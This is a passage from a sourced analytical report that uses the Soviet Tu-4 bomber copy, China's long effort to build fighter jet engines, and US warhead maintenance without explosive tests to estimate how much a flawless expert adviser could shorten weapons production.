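In 1944 several American B-29s got into difficulty after raids on Japanese targets and headed for the Soviet port of Vladivostok. The Soviet Union was not yet at war with Japan, so it detained the crews and kept three flyable aircraft. It badly wanted them because the United States had refused to supply any B-29s and the Soviet air force had only about 32 serviceable four-engine bombers, all of an outdated type.

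On 22 June 1945 Stalin ordered an exact copy of the B-29, later named the Tu-4, and cancelled a bomber that the designer Andrei Tupolev was developing. Tupolev thought his own aircraft could be better. Stalin insisted on a copy because one change would lead to others and slow the work, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Made in the U.S.S.R.* Technicians took one B-29 apart, kept another for reference and flew the third. They measured and photographed about 105,000 parts, and a thousand draftsmen produced 40,000 detailed drawings. The work involved 64 design bureaus and more than 900 factories and research institutes.

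The historian Von Hardesty told CBS News that the design work took about a year and production began in the second year. An oracle could have supplied the drawings and the composition of every alloy on the first day, whereas Soviet laboratories had to work out the compositions from samples. That might have saved most of the first year, but probably not all, because factories also needed time to prepare.

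An oracle could also have helped engineers choose the sheet metal. The B-29's standard aluminium skin was a sixteenth of an inch (1.5875 millimetres) thick, which Soviet mills could not make because they worked in metric sizes. Engineers had to work out the strength each part needed and choose a slightly thicker or thinner Soviet sheet. They did this well enough that the finished aircraft weighed only about one percent more than the original. Advice written for Soviet factories would have specified available sheets from the start.

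Soviet factories couldn't make some other parts even with a sample to copy. Nobody in the Soviet Union could make the large tyres, so agents bought them abroad as war surplus. Instead of copying the American engine, Tupolev used a Soviet one developed from earlier American engines that the country had built under licence. But Soviet engineers did copy the remote-controlled gun system, which used analogue computers and which Western observers had thought too advanced for them.

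The first factory, at Kazan, needed new machine tools, templates and jigs (the frames that hold parts in position during assembly). Thousands of workers had to learn new skills. They worked 12 to 14 hours a day, seven days a week, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber* (2009). Stalin had set a two-year deadline, and the first Tu-4 flew a month before it.

| Event | Date | Months after the order |
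|---|---|---|
| First Tu-4 leaves the factory | 28 February 1947 | 20 |
| First flight | 19 May 1947 | 23 |
| Regular service | 1948–49 | 30–54 |
| First drop of an atomic bomb | 18 October 1951 | 76 |

The aircraft then broke down repeatedly. Engines overheated and caught fire, propellers ran out of control and landing gear failed to extend. The early B-29s had some of the same faults, so a flawless design might have avoided those. Others probably came from the Soviet engine or from inexperienced factories. By 1950 the air force had 288 of the bombers, in nine regiments of 32, and the fleet eventually reached 845.

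The Tu-4 was close to obsolete by then. It could reach Chicago or New York only on a one-way flight, and American losses over Korea soon showed how vulnerable the B-29 had become to jet fighters. Copying a proven aircraft had saved the Soviet Union from choosing a bad design, but the design it copied dated from the early 1940s. An oracle could have offered a better design, though Soviet factories might have found it even harder to build.

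### Whether a richer state would have gained more

Both programmes took place in a country that had lost 26 or 27 million people and much of its industry. Gordin argues that the uranium shortage, run-down heavy industry and civilian needs slowed the bomb more than the physics did. A richer state with the same stolen designs would presumably have needed less than the four years the Soviet Union took.

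The proportional gain could also be larger for a richer state. If the spies saved 18 months, they cut the Soviet programme from 66 months to 48 and made it 1.4 times as fast. If a richer state could do the remaining work in 30 months, the same saving would cut its programme from 48 months to 30, making it 1.6 times as fast. But a state rich enough to pursue several designs at once, as the United States did in the Manhattan Project, might save less than 18 months.

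The close match between the American and Soviet intervals doesn't show how much time the stolen designs saved. The designs may have saved a great deal of time while war damage caused a similar delay, or both effects may have been small. Stalin also had advantages that a richer democracy would lack. The Soviet Union used prison labour to mine uranium and build the production reactor, and it took industrial equipment from Eastern Europe.

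War damage is a weaker explanation for the Tu-4's difficulties. The Soviet aircraft industry was enormous in 1945 and had built some 33,000 of one simple ground-attack aircraft with a largely unskilled workforce. Its trouble with the Tu-4 came mostly from products it had never made, such as giant tyres and complex electronics. A rich country that had never made them would also have had to learn how or buy them abroad.

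Later nuclear programmes offer some evidence from countries without war damage on the Soviet scale. Gordin notes that no country has built a bomb faster than the Manhattan Project did, although every later country knew from the start that a bomb could work. But few of them spent nearly as much, so their slower progress doesn't show how fast a rich country in a hurry could build one.

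## China's jet engines

Since the 1970s China has tried to build fighter engines with the help of foreign drawings, samples and advisers. The first, a British design, took about thirty years to reach full production. War damage slowed the Soviet programmes of the 1940s, but China suffered nothing comparable in this period and spent heavily from about 2010. Its engines therefore better show how long a country can take to make a product reliably once it has the design.

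### How a fighter engine works

A fan at the front of a turbofan draws in air. Some of the air flows around the engine's core, and the rest enters a compressor, where rows of spinning blades squeeze it. Fuel burns in the compressed air, and the hot gas spins a turbine on its way out. The turbine drives the compressor and the fan. Fighters also have an afterburner, which burns extra fuel behind the turbine for short bursts of thrust.

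Hotter gas gives more thrust from an engine of the same size, so designers put the first turbine blades in gas hotter than the melting point of the blades' metal. Air from the compressor keeps the blades cooler than the gas. It runs through passages inside each blade and leaves through tiny holes, spreading a cooler film over the surface. A ceramic coating keeps out more of the heat. The samples in Argonne National Laboratory's *Keep Them Turning* had about 0.2 millimetres of ceramic over 0.1 millimetres of a bonding alloy.

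Spinning also pulls the blades outward with great force, and hot metal slowly stretches under load. Ordinary metal consists of many small crystals, or grains, and at high temperature it tends to give way along the boundaries between them. Foundries avoid these boundaries by casting each blade as a single crystal. The blogger Aakash explains in *Why Jet Engines Aren't "Made In China"* that the metal solidifies through a corkscrew-shaped passage that lets only one crystal through to fill the mould. Dozens of variables must stay within narrow limits during casting. For example, a trace of dissolved gas can leave small grains in the blade, which then fails inspection.

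The blades are fixed to a heavy disc that bears their combined pull. If a disc bursts, the fragments can destroy the aircraft, so the disc's metal must contain no hidden flaws. The parts must also fit together extremely closely. A change of a tenth of a millimetre in the gap around a rotating part can matter, according to *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019).

| Part | What a drawing can specify | What the factory has to control |
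|---|---|---|
| Single-crystal blade | Shape, alloy, direction of the crystal | Furnace temperature, cooling rate, purity of the metal |
| Cooling passages | Position and width of every hole | Moulds that don't shift, accurate drilling |
| Coating | Materials and thickness | Clean surfaces, even bonding |
| Disc | Dimensions, alloy, required strength | Flaws inside the metal, inspection that finds them |
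| Whole engine | Gaps between parts | Assembly, balance, wear over thousands of hours |

Some of the problems in the right-hand column are very small. Mauro Gilli, a researcher at the technical university ETH Zurich, said in an interview (Gady 2019, *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way to Military-Technological Superiority*) that rinsing new welds in water with too much chloroform can cause a disaster. Stolen designs may leave out such details or be out of date.

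A manufacturer can write down some of what its workers need to know, such as furnace schedules, which companies keep secret because a rival could use them. An oracle could supply the furnace settings, but not tacit skills such as a foundry worker's sense that a mould is about to crack.

### The Spey licence

China obtained its first modern turbofan legally. In 1975 a factory in Xian signed a licence to make the Rolls-Royce Spey, which powered Britain's version of the F-4 Phantom fighter. *The Role of Technology Transfers in China's Defense Technological and Industrial Development* (Cheung, Lucyshyn and Rigilano, 2019) reports that the factory acquired advanced machine tools and test equipment and sent 400 engineers and workers to Britain for short courses. But it agreed to assemble only ten engines, six of them from Rolls-Royce kits, because it planned to take a few samples apart and copy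 them.

Rolls-Royce also sent technical experts to Xian. The Chinese did not let them into the production areas but visited them at their hotels to ask questions. This baffled the experts, who thought people learned to make engines by making a lot of them. In effect, the factory used the experts as oracles, who could answer any question but couldn't point out a mistake they had not seen and nobody had thought to mention.

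The factory struggled for the next fifteen years or more. In 1996 it formed a joint venture with Rolls-Royce to make parts for civil engines, including turbine blades. China certified its own version of the Spey, the WS-9, in 2003, and Cheung and colleagues date serial production to the late 2000s. *Powering Proliferation*, a brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, dates the first homegrown engines to as late as 2013. By either date, copying the Spey took longer than Western and Russian companies usually need to develop a new generation of engines.

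Cheung and colleagues think the main reason for the delay was probably a lack of support from China's leaders, who gave priority to nuclear weapons, missiles and spacecraft in the 1960s and 1970s and then cut military budgets sharply in the 1980s. China spent 150 million yuan over twenty years on an earlier engine, about 5% of the cost of a comparable Western programme. Much of the delay had little to do with metallurgy, and better advice would not have fixed the lack of support.

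Holderness and colleagues report that people had expected the Spey, an existing engine, to take about ten years to make. That estimate may have been optimistic, and it was for a factory that already had complete drawings, the right machines and some trained staff.

### The WS-10 and the Russian engines

China began work on its own fighter turbofans in the 1980s. Accounts differ on the origins of the best known, the WS-10. Hackaday's *80 Years From Invention, China Is Struggling With Jet Engines* (2020) mentions reports that it began with the CFM-56, which China bought from the United States in the 1980s. Holderness and colleagues trace it to technology that Russia supplied with the Su-27 fighter. In either case, Chinese engineers had a working engine to take apart.

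China wanted the WS-10 to match the AL-31, the Russian engine in the Su-27, but early versions fell well short in thrust and reliability. At one point Chinese engines reportedly needed an overhaul every 30 flying hours, compared with 400 for the Russian ones, according to Gilli and Gilli. If a fighter flies 200 hours a year, each engine would need an overhaul almost seven times a year instead of once every two years. An air force with such engines can use far fewer fighters than it owns.

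Meanwhile, China bought Russian engines, importing four AL-31s in 2001 and 45 a year by 2011. The imports let the air force expand while engineers improved the WS-10, so the WS-10's problems delayed independence from Russia more than they delayed new fighters.

The J-20, China's first stealth fighter, also started with Russian engines. Three of the four J-20s that flew at the Zhuhai air show in November 2018 still had them. *China's state media gives key details on China's upgraded J-20A, J-20S* (Li, 2026) says a version with Chinese engines appeared at the 2021 show. *China's Upgraded J-20A Stealth Fighter Makes Its Zhuhai Debut* (Newdick, 2026) reports that the WS-10C then became the main engine for production aircraft. China's J-15T naval fighter has also switched from Russian to Chinese engines, according to *Стремление Китая отказаться от российских АЛ-31Ф оценили* (Lenta.ru, 2026).

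The WS-10 succeeded some three to four decades after China started work on fighter turbofans, but it may still wear out quickly. Holderness and colleagues, writing after 2022, say that Chinese engines last at best a quarter as long as Western ones. If so, China would have to build at least four engines to fly the hours that one Western engine provides.

### The WS-15

The WS-10 was a temporary engine for the J-20. In the late 1990s China began work on the more powerful WS-15, which should let the fighter cruise faster than sound without its afterburner. Newdick gives its target thrust as 40,000 pounds, compared with 32,000 to 35,000 for the strongest versions of the WS-10.

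China spent about $22 billion on fighter engines between 2010 and 2015, so money was no longer the obvious problem, but in 2015 a WS-15 exploded during a ground test. Gilli and Gilli quote an anonymous source who said in 2018 that engineers had still not found the main cause. A South China Morning Post report, as summarised by the user SinoSoldier in the defence forum thread *Chinese Engine Development*, gave poor quality control of the single-crystal blades as the likely cause. Both accounts rely on anonymous sources, so neither is well supported. If the blades were the cause, the engineers already knew how to make a good blade but could not yet do so consistently.

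Announcements about the blades came long before a finished engine. In 2017 Chinese state television reported that a private company could mass-produce single-crystal blades (Quwa, *Private Chinese company reportedly capable of producing single-crystal turbine blades*, 2017). The WS-15 first flew on a J-20 in 2022. On 4 December 2026 two production J-20As, an upgraded version of the fighter, were using WS-10 engines when they rehearsed for the Zhuhai show. Newdick suggests that the WS-15 may still have problems, or that the air force may consider the latest WS-10 good enough.

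Four days later, Liang (2026) reported on the Tianshan, a new military engine with single-crystal blades, in *China's new-generation high-thrust Tianshan turbofan engine reaches internationally advanced standards*. State television said the engine was already in China's advanced fighters. It may be the WS-15 under a public name. If so, some WS-15s are in service nearly thirty years after work began, but we can't tell from an air show how many there are or how long they last.

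### Whether complexity makes copying harder

Andrea Gilli, of the NATO Defense College in Rome, and Mauro Gilli argue that such delays are now normal. They start from the number of parts in a combat aircraft, which rose from hundreds in the 1930s to about 300,000 in the 2010s. Parts can interfere with each other, and n parts form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 1,000 parts form about 500,000 pairs and 300,000 form about 45 billion. Most of those pairs never affect each other, but engineers have to find the ones that do.

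In their view, copying is quicker than inventing only if the copier has or can easily get suitable factories, laboratories and skilled people, and if the inventor's know-how spreads. They think both conditions held when Britain launched the battleship Dreadnought in 1906, and that Germany matched it within three to five years. Neither holds for a modern fighter. Soviet spies, for example, obtained information on how to make quiet American submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to use it. Know-how now belongs to whole organisations, and more than 6,000 engineers worked on the American F-35 fighter.

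Chinese hackers took about fifty terabytes of data from the Pentagon, including designs of American stealth fighters. China's J-20 fighter still took about twenty years from program launch to service, roughly as long as the American F-22.

With only two cases, the comparison can't show whether complexity or China's weaker starting point caused the difference. Germany in 1906 was already a leading industrial country, with excellent steel and chemical firms, while China in the 1990s could design only outdated fighters. The article also understates one benefit of copying, a lower price. It says the J-20 was only 14 to 20% cheaper than the F-22, but the prices it gives ($100–120 million against $143 million) imply 16 to 30%.

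Michael Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh responded in the same journal, and the Gillis replied to them, in an exchange published as *Correspondence* (2019). Horowitz had earlier written that specific technologies are not difficult to copy, and had warned that closer links with commercial industry could make military technology "lootable". The Gillis reject this view in their article, arguing that commercial factories lack the necessary precision. They write that military engine makers use machine tools more accurate than any commercial company owns or needs.

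Another critic, Robert Farley, noted that China was behind the United States in stealth but ahead of everyone else. The Gillis replied in *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology*, published in The Diplomat, that second place may matter little when tiny defects decide a fight, and that even a 0.1% chance of engine failure is too high for a single-engine fighter. Still, a country in second place can defeat most opponents, so their reply applies mainly to a war with the United States.

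Stolen files may also contain more know-how than the Gillis allow. Lewis (2014), in *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology*, told a US commission that hacked databases recorded design changes, test results and how American firms had solved production problems. Western companies with factories in China had taught workers to machine and weld to their standards, which made the files easier to use. Lewis thought a country willing to spend billions for decades could succeed, but noted that China was still struggling with jet engines.

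Events since 2019 have supported the Gillis' view that China's progress on jet engines would be slow, but also their critics' view that it would succeed. The Gillis quoted experts who thought China was unlikely to narrow the engine gap soon. Within three years China had shown a J-20 with its own engines, and by 2026 it had largely stopped depending on Russian engines for its newest fighters. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Weapons, Technology, and Export Controls* (2023) calls China a successful "fast follower" that now leads in several military technologies. But the Gillis never claimed that China was bound to fail, and the WS-15's development has been slow even by their standards.

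### What an adviser could add to the drawings

In 1985 the CIA estimated that stolen Western technology could cut up to two years from Soviet weapons projects at an advanced stage of research, and up to five years from those at an earlier stage. The estimate, which Cheung and colleagues cite, covers research time but not production. An oracle should save more time than stolen documents did, because it can answer questions about a particular factory.

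An oracle could begin with furnace settings. A foundry that copies another company's furnace schedule may get bad blades because its furnace heats less evenly or its metal contains different impurities. Soviet engineers had a similar problem when they copied the B-29 and had to rework its skin for metric sheet metal. The oracle could write a schedule for the foundry's own equipment and say which measurements to take during each casting.

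A superhuman adviser could also set inspection rules. Inspectors need to reject blades with flaws that could make an engine explode, without wasting blades whose flaws are harmless. Established companies learned which flaws to reject from years of failures. Their drawings may give the limit without the reason, which makes it risky for anyone copying the engine to change anything.

The largest gain might come from diagnosing failed castings. Aakash says that established manufacturers get usable blades from only 50 to 70% of castings, while a newcomer's share would stay in the "low tens" for years. A simple model shows how small differences in control can produce that gap. Suppose a good blade needs 30 conditions to be right, and each one fails independently of the others. If each is right 98% of the time, the share of good blades is

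0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55, or 55%.

If each is right 94% of the time, the share is

0.94³⁰ ≈ 0.16, or 16%.

To make the 60 blades for a turbine stage, the first foundry would need about 110 castings and the second about 380. An oracle that found the causes of the second foundry's failures could raise its output three and a half times without new furnaces. In the earlier example of a 144-month weapon programme, design advice did not shorten the production ramp-up, but advice on production could.

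Seven years passed between the 2015 explosion and the WS-15's first flight on a J-20, so diagnosing that fault immediately could have saved at most seven years. The actual saving would have been smaller, because engineers needed some of that time to build and test more engines anyway. If they spent most of it looking for the fault, an oracle might have saved several years. Without evidence such as the broken blades or a record of the furnace temperature, though, the oracle could only have listed possible causes and suggested an experiment.

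Gilli and Gilli doubted in 2019 that artificial intelligence could replace human creativity and intuition. Assuming flawless advice sets that doubt aside, but their evidence on testing is still relevant. Computer methods failed to predict a problem with the American F/A-18 fighter, and the manufacturer had to run extensive ground and flight tests to solve it. An oracle might have predicted the problem, but the military would probably still have wanted to test the solution in flight.

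Equipment could cause longer delays. According to Holderness and colleagues, Chinese aerospace firms still import the most complex machine tools, which cut metal along five or seven axes. If foreign suppliers refused to sell them, an oracle could provide drawings, but China would have to build the tools before building the engine. Chip-making machines raise the same problem on a larger scale.

In 2017 the US Air Force studied restarting production of the F-22 fighter, which had stopped six years earlier. It estimated that the restart would cost $10 billion, about a quarter of the cost of 194 aircraft. The United States already had the full design and had built the aircraft before, so an oracle could have removed little of that cost.

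### Running hours

Even a perfectly designed engine needs long testing to show that it will last. Over thousands of hours, hot metal stretches, coatings flake off, and cracks grow a little with every start and stop. If the air force wants an engine that lasts 4,000 hours, a full test would take 167 days of continuous running, or 500 days at eight hours a day. Engineers can shorten the test by leaving out gentle cruising and repeating the hardest parts of a flight. An oracle could help them choose those parts, but some wear depends on time spent at high temperature, which limits how much they can shorten the test.

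Running more test engines helps only with certain faults. If failures occur at random at a constant rate, ten engines running for 3,000 hours each provide as much evidence as one running for 30,000. If none failed in that time, engineers could be about 95% confident that the true rate was below one in 10,000 hours, because at that rate the chance of seeing no failures would be e⁻³, or about 5%. Ten engines running day and night would finish the test in 125 days. But running ten engines for 400 hours each would not reveal a crack that appears only after 3,500 hours.

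The main saving would come from repeating fewer tests. If an engine fails near the end of a 500-day test, engineers must correct the fault and start again. Four such tests would take about five and a half years, so an oracle whose design passed the first time would save about four years, even though the test would be no shorter.

A state in a hurry could also put the engine into service early by approving it for its first 500 hours and keeping a few test engines running ahead of those in the fleet. If a test engine developed a fault at 2,000 hours, the state would have time to replace the affected parts in the fleet. This would be riskier for a single-engine fighter than for the J-20, which has two engines. A cruise missile's engine runs for only a few hours in total, so endurance testing would barely delay it.

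## Maintaining nuclear weapons without explosive tests

The United States conducted its last explosive nuclear test on 23 September 1992. Since then it has kept thousands of warheads in service and rebuilt several types without a full test of any of them, relying on simulation, smaller experiments and the records of old tests. This is probably the longest attempt to do without full tests of a complex weapon, but nearly all of the work has been on designs that the country had tested before 1992.

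### How the laboratories certify a warhead

President George H. W. Bush announced a pause in testing shortly after the last explosion, and President Clinton extended it indefinitely, according to Terry Wallace, a former director of Los Alamos. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency responsible for the warheads, calls the work that replaced testing stockpile stewardship.

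Warhead materials change with age, so technicians take apart a few warheads of each type every year and look for differences. Physicists then simulate the weapon to predict whether a difference matters. Before they rely on a simulation, they check that it reproduces the measurements from past explosive tests. The United States carried out more than a thousand of these tests, and Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) says the 928 in Nevada still inform the modern stockpile. A match is weak evidence that a simulation is reliable if physicists had to adjust the program differently for each test to get it.

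Scientists also run new experiments in tunnels under the Nevada desert, where they shock plutonium with ordinary explosives, using too little plutonium to start a nuclear explosion. The laboratories then use supercomputers to compare the results with data from before 1992, as Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor*, a trade newsletter, explains. NNSA is building two more sites for these subcritical experiments. It also runs more than 1,000 tests of weapon components every year.

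The directors of the three weapons laboratories (Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia) assess every type of warhead each year and write a letter on its safety and reliability. The letters are secret, but Wallace says none has called for a return to testing. That record is weaker evidence than it sounds, because nobody has exploded a warhead since 1992 to check whether the letters were right. Still, the directors had good reason to report any serious doubt, since they are personally responsible for the assessment.

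### Faster computers and a fusion laser

In December 1996 ASCI Red, a supercomputer at Sandia, became the first to perform a trillion calculations a second. El Capitan, at Livermore, performs 1.8 quintillion, according to the NNSA administrator's budget statement to Congress, *Testimony Statement of The Honorable Brandon M. Williams* (Williams, 2026). That is 1.8 million times as fast, so computing power doubled on average about every 17 months for 29 years.

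The gain in detail is much smaller. A simulation divides an object into small cells and calculates what happens in each cell over many short steps of time. Halving the width of the cells makes eight times as many of them, and the steps usually have to be half as long, so the work increases 16 times. If the laboratories spent the whole increase on detail, the cells would be narrower by a factor of

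1,800,000^(1/4) ≈ 37.

Finer cells reduce errors in the calculation. They can't correct a mistaken assumption about how a material behaves, which takes an experiment.

The best known of these experiments take place at the National Ignition Facility, a laser the size of a sports stadium at Livermore. Its beams compress a pellet of hydrogen fuel until the nuclei fuse, producing some of the extreme conditions of a nuclear explosion. Simulations had predicted that a campaign ending in 2012 would achieve ignition, a reaction that largely sustains its own heating. In December 2022, ten years later, the facility first produced more fusion energy than the laser delivered. The designers had excellent simulation codes and long experience with weapons, but nobody had compressed fuel with such a large laser before.

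Results have since improved quickly. On 7 April 2025 the facility produced 8.6 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.08 megajoules of laser energy, a gain of 4.13, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026). The previous record, from February 2024, was 5.2 megajoules. The record shot produced 72% more energy than an earlier shot with the same target design, which had produced 5 megajoules. The laboratory credits the improvement to a better-made target and better delivery of the laser energy. Two shots can't show how much each change contributed, but they do show that the same design can give quite different results depending on how well it is made and fired.

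In February 2026 the National Ignition Facility's director reported that increased damage to the laser's optics had forced a temporary limit on its energy (Brunton, 2026, *National Ignition Facility Update*). The facility had also just completed its first experiment to use fusion energy for modernising the stockpile. In April NNSA approved an upgrade to raise the laser's energy and make its experiments more useful for assessing warheads (NNSA, 2026).

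### Small changes and new designs

Past tests are a much better guide to a slightly altered warhead than to a new one. An invented example shows why. Suppose two theories predict how some quantity y depends on a design choice x:

theory A: y = x

theory B: y = x + 0.02x⁴

The gap between them, as a share of theory A's prediction, is 0.02x³. Suppose all past tests had x between 0 and 1, with measurements accurate to about 3%.

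| Design choice x | Gap between the theories | What past tests can settle |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25% | The gap is too small to matter |
| 1 | 2% | The gap is within measurement error |
| 1.1 | 2.7% | Slightly outside the tests, but the theories still nearly agree |
| 2 | 16% | Nothing: both theories fit every test |
| 3 | 54% | Nothing: both theories fit every test |

A physicist who changed a design's x from 0.9 to 0.95 could use either theory. At x = 2 the choice of theory would matter a great deal, and computing alone could not show which was right. A real warhead has many such quantities, and a design can have familiar values for most of them but a new value for one.

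The laboratories express their confidence in a weapon as a ratio, M/U. The margin, M, is how far the weapon's expected performance exceeds the minimum it needs. The uncertainty, U, is how far the prediction might be wrong. If M/U is well above 1, the weapon should work even if the prediction is off. Suppose a tested warhead has a margin of 20 and an uncertainty of 5, for a ratio of 4. Refurbishing it might cut the margin to 18 and raise the uncertainty to 6, which still gives 3. A new design could have twice the original margin, 40, but if the uncertainty rose to 30, the ratio would be only 1.3.

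The American debate over the Reliable Replacement Warhead, which Congress began funding in 2004, was in effect about these two numbers. Supporters feared that repeated refurbishment would gradually make old warheads differ from the versions that had passed tests. They proposed a new warhead with wider margins that would also be safer and easier to make. Critics replied that an untested warhead might create the pressure to test that the programme was supposed to avoid. In March 2007, NNSA chose Livermore's design from two candidates, mainly because it was closer to designs that had already been tested.

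JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the US government, reviewed the plan that year. It concluded that certification without a test was not yet assured and asked for more experiments, including some on how the weapon might fail and how new manufacturing processes would affect it. Congress then refused further money, and the Obama administration ended the programme in 2009. That year JASON also reviewed refurbished warheads. It found no evidence that accumulated changes had made certification riskier, and thought that similar methods could extend the lives of existing warheads by decades. This removed much of the case for a replacement, although JASON had never said that an untested new design was impossible to certify.

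The bomb dropped on Hiroshima was an entirely new kind of weapon, but the Americans used it without a full test. They trusted its gun-type uranium design because it was simple and had plenty of margin, while they tested the more complicated plutonium design at Trinity first. So a state can sometimes do without tests for a new design if it accepts a crude one. An oracle could look for designs with that sort of margin, but officials would still need some way to judge the oracle's estimate of the uncertainty.

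### Current warhead programmes

NNSA is modernising seven types of warhead at once, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026). Williams gives these dates for four of them.

| Warhead | What it is | First unit or start of production |
|---|---|---|
| B61-13 | A variant of a bomb already in production | May 2025 |
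| W80-4 | A refurbished warhead for an air-launched cruise missile | 2027 |
| W87-1 | A modified warhead for land-based missiles | Early 2030s |
| W93 | A new warhead for submarine missiles | Mid-2030s |

The W93 is the closest thing the United States has to a new warhead design, but NNSA has said that its key nuclear parts will follow designs that are already in service or have passed tests.

Warhead programmes are still slow, even without explosive tests. Generous, Cook and Pruet, writing from Los Alamos in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (2025), say that even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade. The B61-13 took only 19 months from announcement to first unit, nearly a year less than planned, because the factories were already making a very similar bomb. In 2025 NNSA set up a team that aims to demonstrate novel systems within two years and deliver them to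 the military within another two. That is far faster than ordinary warhead programmes, and the team hasn't yet had time to show that it can meet this schedule.

### Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a secret material in the W76, a warhead for submarine missiles. American factories made it in the 1980s and then stopped. When NNSA needed more for refurbished warheads in the 2000s, it no longer knew how to make the material. GAO reported in 2009 that the agency had kept few records and that almost all the experienced staff had retired or left. This loss of knowledge cost $69 million and delayed the programme by at least a year.

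Staff rebuilt the process from the surviving records, but the new material did not behave like the old. According to a Los Alamos account published the same year, one of the original ingredients had contained an essential impurity, which a modern cleaning step removed. The workers of the 1980s hadn't known the impurity was essential either.

Fogbank is only partly an example of lost tacit knowledge, though people often cite it as one. Experienced workers might have got production going sooner, but they could not have told anyone about the impurity, because they had never noticed it. An oracle that gave complete instructions would have specified the impurity from the start and saved most of the lost year, whereas an ordinary expert with the old documents would have repeated the mistake. The case shows how much instructions must include to be complete, and it gives little reason to think that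 making Fogbank would be slow for someone who had such instructions.

### Plutonium cores

The plutonium core of a warhead is called a pit. The United States made more than 1,000 pits a year during much of the Cold War at the Rocky Flats plant in Colorado, which stopped production in 1989. Since then the country has known how to design pits but has had no factory able to make them in large numbers.

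GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2023) describes NNSA's plan to make 80 pits a year at two sites, 30 at Los Alamos and 50 at a new plant at Savannah River in South Carolina. The law calls for reaching that rate as close to 2030 as possible. The target dates have moved several times.

| Date of the forecast | Los Alamos | Savannah River |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | – | 50 a year by 2032 or 2035 |
| January 2023 | 30 a year by 2026 | 50 a year in 2036 |
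| Early 2026 | At least 100 in total by the end of 2028 | Operation delayed until 2035 |

The 2021 forecast comes from Defense Daily's *DOE Approves Cost Range for S.C. Nuke Core Factory*, which put the cost of the Savannah River plant at $6.9 billion to $11.1 billion. Defense Daily also reported the January 2023 dates. The latest Savannah River date comes from a GAO report as summarized by SRS Watch (2026), a campaign group that opposes the plant. The forecasts refer to slightly different milestones, so they don't give an exact measure of the delay.

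Nobody knows what the whole effort will cost. NNSA promised a first full estimate for April 2024, but by April 2026 it still had none that met GAO's standards. It has asked for $4.9 billion for 2027 alone. Between GAO's 2023 assessment and June 2025, total cost overruns on all of NNSA's large construction projects rose from $2.1 billion to $4.8 billion, and combined delays rose from 9 years to 30, according to GAO's *Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2026).

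Los Alamos completed its first pit approved for the stockpile in October 2024. *LANL director optimistic about future despite federal tumult* (Mencinger, 2025) reports that the laboratory's director, Thom Mason, told a public meeting that its plutonium building now runs around the clock. Mason said the laboratory had met its goals but that the number of pits was now secret. Greg Mello, who runs the Los Alamos Study Group, a critic of the laboratory, replied that outsiders could be sure of only one pit. According to Mello, Mason had also said that production was getting lower priority so that workers could install more equipment. If so, the laboratory was making fewer pits now so that it could make more later, and a better pit design would not have removed that choice.

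At his confirmation hearing in April 2025, Williams called pit production the "critical path" to building new weapons or refurbishing old ones, according to the Los Alamos Study Group's copy of a news report. The production rate matters as much as the starting date. Making one new pit for each of the roughly 400 land-based missiles the United States deploys would take more than 13 years at 30 pits a year, or 5 years at 80.

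An oracle could still help with the factory. NNSA blamed one of its late cost estimates on delays in finishing the Savannah River plant's design, and superhuman advice could shorten that work. The advice could also reduce changes during construction. But GAO's reasons for the overruns across NNSA's projects include management, suppliers and input prices, and better designs would improve only some of those.

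Some critics doubt that the United States needs new pits. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *NNSA Releases New Plutonium Life Study* reports that JASON concluded in 2006 that most pit types should last at least a century, and that a new NNSA study found that ageing was not affecting existing weapons. The group argues that the new pits are really for new weapons, which the country can't test under the current moratorium. JASON was more cautious in 2019. It urged NNSA to restore pit production as quickly as it could and said that research on ageing had received too little priority.

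### The 2025 instruction to resume testing

In late October 2025 President Trump said he had told the Pentagon to "start testing our nuclear weapons on an equal basis" with other countries. Many people took this to mean nuclear explosions. Within days Chris Wright, the energy secretary, said the tests under discussion would involve the other parts of a weapon, without a nuclear explosion.

There was no clear decision the following year. In March 2026 officials were still working out how to carry out the instruction, according to Air Force Times' *Nominee to head US nuclear forces sees no need for warhead tests* (2026). NNSA's April budget request had no line for explosive nuclear tests, according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026). In June a Senate committee asked for a briefing on how ready the country was to conduct such a test. On 30 September NNSA set off a large underground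 explosion in Nevada, but it used ordinary chemical explosives.

That experiment was meant to improve detection of other countries' tests. It imitated a "decoupled" explosion, which takes place in a large cavity that muffles the shock. The United States alleged in early 2026 that China had secretly tested a nuclear weapon this way in June 2020, and China called the claim "entirely unfounded", according to Singh (2026) in *US says it conducted experiment*. Atwood and Winkie (2026) reported in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* that by October the two governments were discussing visits to each other's nuclear sites.

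Leaders of the weapons programme say that explosive tests would add little to their confidence in existing warheads. Wright told the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) in May that tests were not needed "to assure the reliability of our weapons". Williams agreed on the technical point but said that the decision to test also involved politics and deterrence. A president might want a test to impress a rival, for example, even if American scientists learned nothing from it.

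The argument for testing is stronger for new weapons. Robert O'Brien, a national security adviser in Trump's first term, wrote in 2024 that the United States should test new weapons in the real world and not just with computer models, as Arms Control Today's *No Need to Test, Says NNSA Nominee* reports. O'Brien did not show that any planned warhead needs such a test, and the current programmes' reliance on older designs suggests that none does. But the objection to relying on computer models alone is hard to answer for a design far outside past experience.

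A return to testing might also help other countries more than the United States. Losey's *Experts: Full nuclear weapons tests would backfire on US* (2025) reports that experts expect rivals would test too and catch up on nuclear knowledge. China has acknowledged only 45 tests, so it would probably learn more from each new test than the United States would. Much of the American lead in simulation therefore consists of measurements from past tests, which a rival with a faster computer would still lack. A flawless oracle would reduce that lead if the rival trusted its answers.

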